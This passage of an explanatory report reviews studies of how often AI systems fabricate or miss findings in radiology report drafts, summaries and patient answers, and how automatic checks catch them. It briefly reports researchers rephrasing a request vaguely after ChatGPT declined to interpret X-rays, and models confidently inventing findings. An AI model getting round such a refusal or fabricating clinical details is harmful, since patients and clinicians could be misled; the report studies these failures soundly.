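A single error rate can also hide how much worse a model does on sick patients than on healthy ones. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes the ReXrank Challenge, which tested 24 models on 10,000 examinations from 67 American sites. MAIRA-2 produced drafts without a significant error for 92% of normal examinations but only 42% of abnormal ones. MedVersa, the best model on abnormal examinations, did so for 89% of normal examinations and 43% of abnormal ones. Only 12% of MedVersa's drafts for abnormal examinations met a stricter standard that allowed no "actionable" error.

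If 70% of a clinic's X-rays were normal, MAIRA-2's results would give an overall success rate of 77%. On a ward where 10% were normal, the rate would be 47%. A vendor could honestly report either number, so a hospital should ask for separate success rates on normal and abnormal X-rays and apply them to its own mix of patients.

Wang and Li seem to have found the opposite, since normal X-rays had the highest proportion of severe hallucinations in their study. Differences in the models and prompts may help explain this. Most of the ReXrank models learned to write chest X-ray reports from radiologists' reports, which contain many descriptions of normal findings that are usually right for a healthy patient. Wang and Li mainly tested general-purpose models, and one of their three prompts asked for diagnoses even when the X-ray was normal. Even so, GPT-5.1 had a lower overall error rate on normal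 X-rays (54%) than on abnormal ones (70–79%).

The ReXrank scores also came from automatic comparisons with the original reports, and different scoring methods can rank the same model very differently. On one public collection of 590 examinations, MAIRA-2 ranked third of 24 by FineRadScore, which uses a language model to grade errors, and second from last by GREEN.

Results also varied by site. MedVersa ranked first at several sites but 17th to 20th at others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drafting chest X-ray reports "remains fundamentally unsolved". The challenge closed in March 2025 and did not include AIRead, so newer models may do better. But the variation between sites suggests that results from one hospital may not hold at another.

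### Would a radiologist accept the draft?

Some researchers ask radiologists whether they would accept a report, rather than counting its errors. Acceptance rates depend on how much revision the radiologists allow. In a study led by Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital, seven chest radiologists judged reports by KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, the radiologists found 88.4% of the model's reports acceptable with at most minor revision, compared with 89.2% of radiologists' reports. When they allowed no revision, the rates were 66.8% for the model and 75.7% for radiologists.

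KARA-CXR detected 81.2% of the X-rays with abnormalities that needed follow-up, while the radiologists detected 59.4%. It also raised false alarms on 19% of the other X-rays, compared with 6.4% for the radiologists. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 100 had such an abnormality, the software would find 81 of them and wrongly flag 171 of the other 900, while the radiologists would find 59 and wrongly flag 58. Most of the radiologists surveyed did not consider the software reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

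*Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of AIRead on 2,145 X-rays. Four radiologists would have endorsed 70.5% of its reports unchanged, compared with 73.3% of radiologists' reports and 29.6% of those by GPT-4Vision, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time. The early AIRead also detected 181 of 190 pneumothoraces. Radiologists had identified those 190 by reading the X-rays, so the count would not include a pneumothorax visible only on CT. This may explain why the detection rate is higher than the seven out of nine in Seoul.

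Accepted reports could still contain false findings. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) gives the same study's false-positive rates as 11.3% for the AI reports and 9.7% for the radiologists'. Its text describes the 11.3% as 1,527 of 8,580 ratings, which would be 17.8%. The count of 971 in its summary table does give 11.3%. The abstract by Hong and colleagues has a similar error, printing 8,680 as a denominator where only 8,580 fits the percentage. Neither mistake changes the conclusion, but a hospital should recalculate such percentages before using them in a safety case.

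In an older study of KARA-CXR, *Validation of a Deep Learning Chest X-ray Interpretation Model*, Lee, Lee and Kwon (2023) had two radiologists judge reports on 2,000 X-rays. The radiologists found hallucinations in about 24% of KARA-CXR's reports and about 62% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT declined direct requests to interpret an X-ray, so the researchers asked it more vaguely to "tell me more about what is going on". Soombit.ai's software has very likely improved since then, but the fall from 24% to AIRead's 0.3% also involves different readers, patients and rules.

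### General-purpose models

General-purpose models have usually done worse than the best specialised ones. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* tested several general-purpose models on X-rays, CT and MRI, and recorded hallucinations in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments. Rates were similar for CT (71.7%), X-rays (73.9%) and MRI (78.3%). Nearly all the hallucinations involved an invented finding. The models confused the type of scan or the part of the body in only 4.6% of assessments.

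When the researchers supplied clinical context, the share of answers with invented findings fell from 81.4% to 67.4%. This is encouraging because a hospital would normally supply the reason for the scan. But the improvement does not show that the models read the scans any better, since a model can predict pneumonia from a reported fever and cough without using the image.

The published rates for Google's Gemini models show how much the definition matters: 51.7% for Gemini 2.0 in this study, 10.8% for Gemini 2.5 in a comparison of four drafting models, and 71.2% for Gemini 3 Flash in HalluCXR. It is very unlikely that the models themselves changed that much between versions. HalluCXR counted missed findings as hallucinations. In the four-model comparison, a hallucination was probably something absent from the model's input, such as an earlier scan, since that is how Eun Kyoung Hong, who carried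 out the comparison, defined the term for RSNA.

Mall and colleagues give the other three rates, apparently from the same comparison, as 5.7% for their company's Harrison.Rad 1, 19.3% for MAIRA-2 and 53.8% for MedRAX. MAIRA-2's rate is close to the 17.4% from Seoul, which suggests studies with similar definitions can produce similar results. Gemini 2.5 had the second-lowest hallucination rate of the four, but each radiologist chose its report as the best less than 10% of the time.

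There is little evidence on newer general-purpose models. Mall and colleagues compared Harrison.Rad 1.5 with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and report that only their own model passed a simulated radiology examination. Their company designed and ran the test, and an examination score does not measure how often a model fabricates content.

These models also miss many findings when the prompt doesn't say what to look for. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six models, both general-purpose and medical, on 247 X-rays, 154 of which showed a single nodule, averaging 17 mm. Most of the models were asked only for a concise report, and they overlooked most of the nodules. The Seoul results are similar. Of 112 patients with nodules or masses, Lingshu reported the finding in one, AIRead in 41, and the radiologists in 23.

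None of these rates count the reports that a model may invent when it receives no image. The leading models that Asadi and colleagues tested usually invented a report in that situation.

### Beyond chest X-rays

Most of the evidence concerns chest X-rays. Of the 101 studies of AI-written medical reports that Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed, 36 covered chest X-rays and only 11 covered CT or the related PET/CT. They judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias. Researchers often did not explain how they had handled failed or unusable reports. If they excluded these reports, the published error rates are too low. A hospital that wants drafts for CT will have little choice but to ask the vendor for unpublished results, and should also ask about failed drafts.

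*A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* covers another type of scan, coronary angiography, in which doctors film the heart's arteries with X-rays. Two readers judged reports without knowing whether a model or a doctor had written them. They flagged a hallucinated finding in 17% of assessments of the AI reports and 14% of those of the doctors' reports, a difference that could easily be chance. But they rated 24% of the AI reports unacceptable, compared with 12% of the doctors'. The unacceptable AI reports had almost always missed a serious narrowing near the start of a major artery. As in Seoul, the hallucination rate alone would have been misleading about which reports were safe.

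The table below lists the main rates with their definitions. Where a study measured success, the rate is the share that failed.

| Study | What counts as an error | Denominator | Rate for AI | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Information that one frontal X-ray cannot supply | 1,425 ratings per source | 0.3–17.4% | 0.1%, after exclusions |
| Lim and colleagues | Unacceptable, clinically significant disagreement (3b) | 1,434 ratings per source | 5.3–43.0% | 13.9% |
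| Wang and Li | Any invented or missed finding, by keyword program | 2,568 outputs per model | 61.9–82.3% | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any significant error, by automatic scoring | Normal and abnormal examinations, separately | MAIRA-2: 8% and 58% | None |
| KARA-CXR study, from AuntMinnie | Report not acceptable without revision | Radiologists' assessments | 33.2% | 24.3% |
| Hong and colleagues | Radiologist would not endorse the report unchanged | 8,580 ratings per source | 29.5% | 26.7% |
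| *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* | Invented finding, or wrong scan type or body part | 2,520 assessments | 74.4% | None |
| *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* | Hallucinated finding | 174 AI and 191 human assessments | 17% | 14% |

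## Reading the published error rates for rewritten and summarised reports

Published hallucination rates for models that only rewrite text range from zero to about 25% of reports. These rates should be easier to measure than the rates for drafts generated from images, because a reader can compare the output with its source text. But many researchers ask clinicians to rate the quality of the text and never count the unsupported statements.

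### Impressions

*Comparison of AI-Generated Radiology Impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 200 CT reports on patients at a Florida cancer centre, 50 from each of four radiologists. Each model wrote a new impression for every report, using the findings, the reason for the scan and the scanning protocol. One was a commercial system from Rad AI, which the company had trained further on two to five years of each radiologist's own reports. The other was GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, prompted with more than a dozen instructions on how to write an impression.

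Ten clinicians rated the two new impressions and the radiologist's original without knowing which was which. The four radiologists rated their own cases, and three other radiologists and three oncologists rated 80 cases each. The radiologists scored correctness from 1 to 3, with 3 the best. All ten clinicians scored the likelihood and extent of possible harm from 1 (none or low) to 3. The three independent radiologists gave these average scores:

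| Source of impression | Correctness | Likelihood of harm | Extent of harm | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologist | 2.80 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 41 words |
| Rad AI's custom model | 2.85 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 34 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.88 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 75 words |

The other two groups also gave low harm scores, which is encouraging, but an average close to 1 can include a fair number of worrying cases. The averages and spread of the scores imply that the independent radiologists rated the extent of harm above the lowest level for about 19% of the custom model's impressions, compared with 11% of the original ones. Phadke and colleagues write that neither group of radiologists saw a significant difference in harm between human and AI impressions, but their table gives P = 0.03 for this comparison. It is one of 42 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the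 study does not establish that the human and AI impressions are equally safe.

The larger problem is that the raters disagreed about which impressions were wrong. Within each group of three, two people rated the same 40 cases. Phadke and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the independent radiologists, alpha was 0.67 for conciseness but only 0.03 for correctness, and 0.05 and 0.07 for the two harm scores.

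Alpha tends to be low when almost every score is the same. Suppose two radiologists each mark five impressions out of 100 as flawed, but not the same five. They agree on 90 of the 100, yet alpha would be about zero. That is still a bad result for someone looking for fabrications, because neither radiologist confirmed any error the other found. Phadke and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to legitimate differences in clinical judgement. This is plausible for usefulness or level of detail, but less so for correctness, since whether the findings mention a left effusion is a matter of fact.

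They also did not count fabrications separately, so a recommendation the radiologist never made and a slightly wrong measurement could each lower the correctness score from 3 to 2. Recommendations in particular should have their own count, because the automatic judge in the Philips impression study rewarded them whether or not they were appropriate.

Both groups of radiologists strongly preferred the original and custom impressions to GPT-4.1's. This was apparently because GPT-4.1's impressions were too long, since the radiologists rated them about as correct as the others. The oncologists had no clear preference and rated the extent of possible harm slightly lower for GPT-4.1. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that radiologists preferred its model without having shown that the model was more accurate.

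Rad AI funded the study, and seven of the 14 authors work or have worked for the company or have a contract with it. According to the paper, the funder had no role in preparing the manuscript, but a current or former Rad AI employee wrote the first draft.

An earlier study, *Comparison of a Specialized Large Language Model with GPT-4o*, reports factual agreement more directly. It compares GPT-4o with LLM-RadSum, a model trained on 956,219 reports. Senior radiologists and clinicians assessed both models' impressions for 1,800 reports. AuntMinnie's *Should hospitals pursue local domain LLM adaptation for radiology reports?* says that 88.9% of LLM-RadSum's impressions were completely consistent with the facts in the original report, compared with 43.1% of GPT-4o's.

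The gap looks much smaller in the study's abstract. According to the abstract, more than 81.5% of LLM-RadSum's outputs met the required standards and at least 27.8% of GPT-4o's needed adjustment. These figures appear to be LLM-RadSum's worst result and GPT-4o's best across four criteria, only one of which was factual consistency. The 11.1% of LLM-RadSum impressions that fell short on consistency is also not a fabrication rate, since an omission or a change of emphasis could make an impression less than completely consistent.

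LLM-RadSum may also do less well on reports from outside. Its median score for overlap with the radiologists' own impressions was 0.75 on the internal test reports but 0.44 on the external ones. A lower score does not necessarily mean more errors, because a summary can be worded differently from the radiologist's and still be correct.

### Structured reports

Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, did count unsupported content. They used gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI that a hospital can run on its own computers, to turn old German reports into structured ones. The model chooses one of 150 templates by identifying the type of scan, then the part of the body, then the clinical question. It then fills in the template's fields from the report and enters "not mentioned" where the report lacks the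 information. The software prevents the model from adding fields, but the model can still write something false in a free-text field.

Five trainee radiologists corrected the results field by field against the original reports and flagged any content that the originals did not support. They flagged 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). With so few cases, the true rates could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.3% for X-rays and from 0.7% to 3.2% for CT. The trainees edited far more than they flagged, changing 11.3% of the 24,638 fields.

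Puttkammer and colleagues also gave each report a similarity score. A second language model turns the text in each field into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The list works like an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the arrow for the model's text (a) and the arrow for the trainees' corrected text (b):

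similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the two arrows' lengths. Identical texts score 1. The average score was 0.95 for X-ray reports and 0.97 for CT reports.

All 11 flagged reports had scores in the lowest 30% for their type of scan, but this is partly due to how the score is calculated. It compares the output with the corrected version, so a trainee who deletes an invented sentence lowers the score. The trainees also left 26% of the CT reports unchanged. Those reports scored 1 automatically, and none of them could be a flagged report. In everyday use, there would be no corrected version to help find fabrications. Puttkammer and colleagues suggest comparing the output with the original report instead, but they did not test this.

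A senior radiologist then identified the main error in the 50 lowest-scoring reports of each type. Of these 100 reports, 63 had incomplete content, 29 had content that was wrong or in the wrong place, and four had a hallucination. The radiologist left the other four unclassified. Puttkammer and colleagues consider omissions the easier problem because a reader can see an empty field but cannot tell that a sentence is invented. That holds only if the reader knows the field should contain something. If a radiologist described a small effusion and the model entered "not mentioned", the reader would conclude that the radiologist had not commented on it. A field that contains only one of two findings looks complete.

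The 1.0% and 1.5% rates cover only reports whose template the trainees considered appropriate. In a separate random sample, the model chose appropriate templates for 82% of reports overall, but for only 54% of those covering several parts of the body. One common mistake was using a pelvis template for a report on an X-ray of an arm or leg taken after surgery.

The software then structured 2.1 million reports without human review. If the measured rates apply to the whole archive, about 20,000 of its X-ray and CT reports contain something the radiologist did not write. This is a rough estimate, because the test sample deliberately included rare templates. Researchers looking for groups of similar patients may be able to tolerate that many errors, but a single error could mislead a doctor treating one of those patients.

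### The wrong side of the body

Models have done much worse at summarising stroke procedures. In a mechanical thrombectomy, a doctor guides a thin tube into a blocked artery in the brain and removes the clot. The impression should state which artery the doctor reopened, on which side, and how well the blood flowed afterwards. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, trained seven small models on 1,900 of these reports from a Berlin hospital and tested them on another 100. A trainee radiologist checked the summaries from the four best models against the detailed findings and consulted a senior neuroradiologist about discrepancies.

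Between 23% and 25% of the summaries contained a hallucination, depending on the model. Wrong sides made up 45% of all hallucinations and wrong vessels another 31%. Many summaries did not mention a side, and those that did were completely correct about it only 70% to 79% of the time.

These errors are easy to make and hard to notice. The findings may mention arteries on both sides of the brain, so "left" and "right" can both be likely next words, and the sentence reads equally well with either. Eminovic and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead to unnecessary scans or treatment in the wrong place. In the sample chest X-ray report, the same mistake would place the pneumothorax in the left lung, where the patient has only an effusion.

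In one of the study's examples, the patient bled during the procedure, and the bleeding stopped on its own. The models' summaries all omitted the bleeding and stated that there had been no complications. A checklist that counted only omissions or only fabrications would catch just one of these two errors.

The gap between these rates and the 1.0% and 1.5% from the archive study probably has several causes. The tasks are very different. Filling in a template is mostly copying, with field names that indicate what to look for and "not mentioned" as an acceptable answer, whereas writing an impression requires selecting the details that matter. The prompt for the stroke summaries also emphasised the score for restored blood flow, but 17 of the 100 test reports had no such score in their findings. A model that has learned from impressions containing the score may supply one anyway, much as chest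 X-ray models write "unchanged" without a prior study.

The models differed too. The four stroke models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion, although it uses only about 5 billion of them at a time. AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* reports that one system for summarising patients' records was 93.3% accurate and 62% complete with GPT-4o mini, and 97.9% accurate and 95.5% complete with the newer GPT-5-mini. The better model left out far less, but the gain in accuracy was much too small to explain a gap between 25% and 1%.

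The definition of hallucination may explain much of the remaining difference between the rates. Eminovic and colleagues counted a wrong side as a hallucination. In the archive study, a trainee might have corrected a wrong side without flagging it, and the senior radiologist had a separate category for wrong content. Without wrong sides and wrong vessels, the hallucination rate for the stroke summaries would fall to roughly 6%. A hospital comparing vendors should therefore ask how each one classifies a "left" that should have been "right".

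### Plain-language summaries

*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for patients, combining the results of 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 2.16 out of 5 for the original reports and 4.04 for the simplified versions. The combined error rate was 7.2% across the 13 studies that gave usable figures. Two studies reported clinically significant errors, in 38 of 4,037 reports (0.9%).

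The 7.2% includes missing and inaccurate content as well as fabrications, so it is not a fabrication rate. The simple total across the 13 studies is lower, at 4.5% (353 incorrect reports among 7,774), but the statistical method behind the 7.2% gives small studies more weight than their size alone would. Many of the models were already old when the review came out. Clinicians scored GPT-4's summaries at 4.77 out of 5 for accuracy and GPT-3.5's at 4.09, so current models may well do better than the combined figure suggests.

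*A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025) counts additions separately. The researchers gave 100 cancer patients standard CT reports and another 100 a version simplified by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Radiologists reviewed the simplified reports and found the following problems:

| Problem | Share of reports | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
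| Inappropriate addition | 3% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Factual error | 6% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Omission | 7% | 2% | 1% | 4% |

With only 100 reports, the true rate of additions could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. None of the three additions was severe, but four factual errors and four omissions were. The simplified reports cut the median reading time from seven minutes to two, and patients found them much easier to understand.

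Some studies report no fabrications. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, four neuroradiologists each checked 30 summaries and found none. However, a model that fabricated something in 9% of its summaries would still have about a 6% chance of producing 30 without any fabrications. In 18% of their ratings, the neuroradiologists thought the summary underemphasised a finding, and in 12% they thought it overemphasised one. A summary can therefore mislead a patient even if every statement in it is based on the report.

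Patients' preferences are a poor guide to accuracy. *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (Magni, Pavan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten breast reports that GPT-4 had shortened to 50 words each. Patients preferred the AI version in 63% of 2,965 comparisons. Twenty physicians had assessed the same ten summaries beforehand. They found that no summary omitted the side of the body or gave the wrong cancer-risk category, but they judged summaries potentially misleading in 10.5% of ratings and less than "correct" in 28%. The patients could not see these problems because they were judging how clear and kind the text was.

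### Answers to patients' questions

Patients can also ask a chatbot about their report. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 200 reports from a Boston hospital. GPT-4o wrote ten types of question about each report, phrased as a patient might ask them. Three other models answered all 2,000 questions twice, once with the report alone and once with added details such as the patient's age, sex, race and insurance. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the 12,000 answers as accurate, as incomplete or ambiguous, or as seriously wrong.

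Averaged over the three models, 98.1% of answers explaining medical terms were accurate, compared with 82.3% of answers about how certain a diagnosis was. But one small model accounts for most of that drop:

| Model | Accurate on medical terms | Accurate on diagnostic certainty | Hallucinations in questions about a finding's details | Serious errors given with confidence of 8 or more out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
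| Grok 4 | 98.5% | 92.0% | 6.8% | 7 of 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.0% | 92.5% | 7.5% | 16 of 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.8% | 62.3% | 12.2% | 106 of 113 |

All three models hallucinated most on questions about the details of a finding, such as its exact location or size. Reports often omit these details, and a model may invent them to produce a helpful answer.

The last column adds up to 129 of 146 serious errors, or 88%. (Shin and colleagues report 131 serious errors in the abstract and do not explain the difference.) The models were confident about nearly everything, which makes the 88% less alarming than it looks. GPT-4o mini's answers were inadequate 16% of the time, both overall and when it gave a confidence of 8 or more, so a patient would learn almost nothing from the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores may have been slightly more informative, since it was highly confident in about 97%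 of all its answers but only 62% of its serious errors.

Gemini's scoring is another reason for caution about the 88%. Radiologists rechecked 1,200 of the answers, including 17 that Gemini had scored as seriously wrong. The final panel agreed about only three of these and considered 11 fully accurate. It also found two serious errors that Gemini had scored as accurate. Overall, the panel rated 97% of the rechecked answers accurate, compared with Gemini's 90%. Some of the confident "errors" in the full set were therefore probably good answers that the model was right to be confident about.

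Radiologists too can miss a false reassurance when the rest of a summary reads well. One report described four broken ribs, and the patient also had a dislocated hip. In its summary, GPT-4o mini wrote that there were no serious fractures. Two of the three radiologists first gave the summary full marks, and the third marked it incomplete. All three changed their ratings to seriously wrong after reading Gemini's explanation.

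Personal details sometimes made the answers worse. One simulated patient asked about a rib fracture that the report did not confirm. Given only the report, Grok replied that the report mentioned no such fracture. When also given the patient's age, 87, Grok described how the fracture would heal and added that Medicare should cover the follow-up visits. Such cases were uncommon. Adding personal details lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points for any model, and none of these drops was statistically significant on its own.

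### Who checks the summary

The answer varies by setting. In the cancer trial, radiologists had to review every simplified report. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which a radiologist checked three AI summaries of lung cancer screening reports before researchers showed them to 1,815 volunteers. The volunteers reported better understanding and less anxiety. These findings are therefore evidence for checked summaries, and a patient who reads an unchecked one might be reassured by something false.

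Radiology Business' *Primary care providers embrace AI-generated imaging results explanations* describes a tool at Stanford in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafts a comment on a test result for the clinician who ordered the test to check and send to the patient. Of the 244 clinicians who tried it, 93 answered a survey, and just over half of those thought it was ready for wide use. Respondents named accuracy and completeness as the main barriers. They estimated that the tool saved 1.1 minutes on average, though for some it took up to 3.3 minutes longer. Checking the draft carefully could easily take up the time saved.

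Alabed and colleagues doubt that most radiology departments have time to review every summary, and they consider it unsettled who is responsible for releasing one. Radiologists are best placed to check the technical content, but the referring doctor knows what the result means for the patient. None of the 38 studies in their review examined summaries in everyday use.

Hardner (2026), in *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First*, cites research showing that patients open 44% of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does. He also interviewed Morris Panner, president of the imaging software company Intelerad, who had put his own scan results into an AI model and learned that he was probably fine. Nobody checks an answer like that unless the patient takes it to a doctor. *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports—but Errors Are Possible* (The ASCO Post, 2025) reports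 that the researchers behind the cancer trial advise patients not to use chatbots this way without a physician's help. But a hospital that releases the report at once and the checked summary days later gives patients a strong reason to ignore that advice.

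## Adding automatic checks to the draft

A hospital or vendor can add automatic checks at several points before a draft reaches the radiologist. Some change the model or its input so that the model fabricates less. Others examine the finished draft and flag, delete or withhold doubtful statements. Most of these checks reduce false statements, but they also tend to flag or delete true ones.

### Measures inside the model

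The earliest measure is to remove references to earlier scans from the training reports. This nearly eliminated invented comparisons when researchers retrained a model on the cleaned text. Banerjee and colleagues tried training on pairs of reports, which achieved less. Salehi and colleagues summarise the result as a 4.8-fold reduction in spurious mentions of earlier scans, although the share of reports with at least one such mention fell by only about half. Both figures can be right, because a report that loses three of its four spurious mentions still counts towards that share.

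If a model never writes comparisons, its reports can't show the referring doctor whether an effusion has grown. Supplying the real prior study avoids this problem, and both Northwestern's model and Microsoft's MAIRA-2 accept one. If the archive returns no prior study, the software could flag words such as "unchanged" and "stable" in the draft. This word search raises some false alarms, but it takes little computing and is easy to understand.

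Supplying missing information can also help with text. Salehi and colleagues cite a study of a model that gave advice on contrast material, the substances that make parts of the body stand out on a scan. Hallucinations appeared in 8% of its outputs, but in none when the software first retrieved relevant documents for the model. A hospital could use the same method for the follow-up recommendations in an impression. It would not help with the findings, because guidelines don't contain information about whether a particular patient has a broken rib.

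MAIRA-2 can also link each finding to a marked region of the image, which researchers call grounding. If the draft reports a right pneumothorax, the radiologist can look at the marked area. This makes a false finding quicker to check, but the same model produces both the sentence and the mark, so it can draw a box around normal lung. Grounding helps little when the draft wrongly rules out a finding, since "no pneumothorax" has no abnormal region to mark.

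### How often an alarm is right

Checks on the finished draft raise alarms, and a radiologist will pay attention to them only if enough are right. That depends on the checker, but also on how many reports are faulty to begin with:

share of alarms that are right = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the share of reports that are faulty, d is the share of faulty reports that the checker catches, and f is the share of sound reports that it wrongly flags. The table shows the results for a hypothetical checker with d = 80% and f = 5% on two sets of 1,000 reports. In one set, 1% are faulty, about the rate of unsupported content in the structured X-ray reports from the German archive. In the other, 17.4% are faulty, which is MAIRA-2's rate in Seoul if each rating counts as one report.

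| Per 1,000 reports | 1% faulty | 17.4% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports caught | 8 | 139 |
| Faulty reports missed | 2 | 35 |
| Sound reports wrongly flagged | 50 | 41 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 14% | 77% |

If 1% of reports were faulty, a radiologist would have to check about 58 alarms to find eight faulty reports, and might soon stop reading the alarms. A vendor that tested the same checker on equal numbers of faulty and sound reports would find that 94% of its alarms were right. For half the alarms to be right when 1% of reports are faulty, the checker could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of sound reports.

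Better drafts therefore make a checker's alarms less reliable, even if the checker stays the same. In practice, the checker might also catch a smaller share of the faults, since those left in good drafts may be harder to detect.

### Sampling several drafts

If a model has guessed a finding, it may not make the same guess again. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a check that doesn't need access to the model's internals. The VLM writes one draft with little randomness and then ten more with greater randomness. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence in the first draft, and the software flags sentences with too little support. For the drafting model MedVersa, the researchers used 300 reports to set the limit at six of the ten, aiming to flag no more than about 5% of correct sentences.

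On another 208 reports, RadFlag caught 147 of MedVersa's 522 hallucinated sentences (28%) and wrongly flagged 54 of 906 correct ones (6%). Its flags were right 73% of the time, partly because more than a third of all the sentences counted as hallucinated. If only 5% had been hallucinated, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have made about one flag in five right. Reports with fewer than two flagged sentences still contained 1.9 hallucinations on average, compared with 4.2 in the rest.

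The main weakness of resampling is that a model can repeat the same false statement every time. RadFlag worked well on statements about bones and medical devices, but it flagged similar numbers of true and false sentences about the lungs, the heart and the pleura (the lining around the lungs). One possible reason is that models strongly tend to write the same things about common findings such as effusions.

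RadFlag is also a poor check on invented comparisons. If the draft described the heart as "unchanged" and another sample described it as normal, GPT-4 was instructed to count this as partial support, which was enough to keep the sentence from being flagged. Zhang and colleagues chose test reports with few references to earlier scans. Another limitation is that GPT-4 both helped to flag sentences and judged which were hallucinated. Clinicians agreed with its judgments on 84% of 547 sentences.

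A later version of the idea measures disagreement more precisely. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, asked a model each question about an image 15 times and had it group the answers that meant the same thing. They then calculated the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₁₀ pᵢ

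Here pᵢ is the share of the 15 answers that fall in group i. The entropy is zero if all the answers agree and about 1.18 if they all differ. At the stricter of two settings, the software gave no answer when the entropy was above 0.3. Even then, it would still give an answer if a model answered "pneumothorax" nine times and "no pneumothorax" six times, because the entropy would be 0.29.

With this setting, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but it answered only 334 of the 706 questions. Much of the gain came from skipping the hard ones. In the larger of the two question sets, 294 of the 305 questions it answered were about the type of scan, the viewing plane or the organ. It answered only 11 of the set's 125 questions about abnormalities and got four right. GPT-4.1 answered 31 of them and got three right, a slightly lower accuracy than when it answered all 125. It was often consistently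 wrong on these questions, and resampling would not reveal such errors.

Wienholt and colleagues tested short questions, not reports. They put the cost at about $0.72 per question. At that rate, checking ten sentences separately could cost about $7 per report.

### Comparing the draft with a separate detector

A separate program that analyzes the image independently can catch errors that the drafting model makes every time. FactCheXcker (2024) does this for measurements. If a draft gives the position of a breathing tube, FactCheXcker uses a separate tool to measure it on the X-ray and corrects the number in the draft.

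*CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) applied the same approach to findings. The software first splits the draft into checkable statements. An image classifier then labels 14 categories, such as pneumothorax or fracture, as present or absent on the X-ray. GPT-4.1 writes a short program that looks up each statement in the classifier's results, and a smaller language model rewrites the draft to match. The process took about nine seconds and cost less than one cent per report.

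The researchers tested it on 4,145 X-rays, using labels extracted from the radiologists' reports as the answer key. For drafts by MedGemma, precision (the share of reported labels that were right) rose from 19.2% to 46.8%. But one of the 14 labels is "no finding", which accounts for more than half of the answer key, and another covers medical devices. For the 12 abnormalities alone, the published results imply that precision rose from about 12% to 25%. The approximate counts behind those figures show what the check removed:

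| Finding (X-rays that showed it) | Correctly reported, before and after | Falsely reported, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (101) | 32, then 15 | 344, then 28 |
| Pleural effusion (444) | 196, then 99 | 918, then 164 |
| Enlarged heart (188) | 100, then 66 | 720, then 218 |
| All 12 abnormalities (2,012) | 656, then 424 | 4,600, then 1,300 |

The check removed about 14 false findings for every true one, but drafts also correctly reported 17 fewer pneumothoraces. The results for MAIRA-2 were similar, with correctly reported pneumothoraces falling from 25 to 10. The six-model voting that Wang and Li tested had the same drawback. It would be safer to leave rejected findings visible with a warning, because the radiologist loses a useful prompt if the software silently deletes a true one.

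A separate detector can also be wrong. In one example, the draft mentioned a chest tube on the right. The software could not check this because the classifier has no category for chest tubes, and its broader category for devices came back negative. The classifier also gives a point on the image for each category, meant to show where the evidence is. Eight of the 14 categories, including enlarged heart, fracture and "no finding", had exactly the same point. If the coordinates are fractions of the image's width and height, that point is near a corner, where a heart could not be.

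Guo and colleagues trained the classifier on the same kind of labels they used to score the results, which probably raised its score. They also ran the programs written by GPT-4.1 without isolating them from the rest of the computer, and warn that a malicious one could delete files. No program did this in the test, but a hospital would need to prevent it.

### Withholding uncertain statements

Software can also hold back anything that falls below a confidence threshold. Developers can set this threshold with a method called conformal prediction. They choose an acceptable error rate, and the method finds a threshold that meets it on examples that someone has already judged. If new cases resemble those examples, the method guarantees the same error rate on average.

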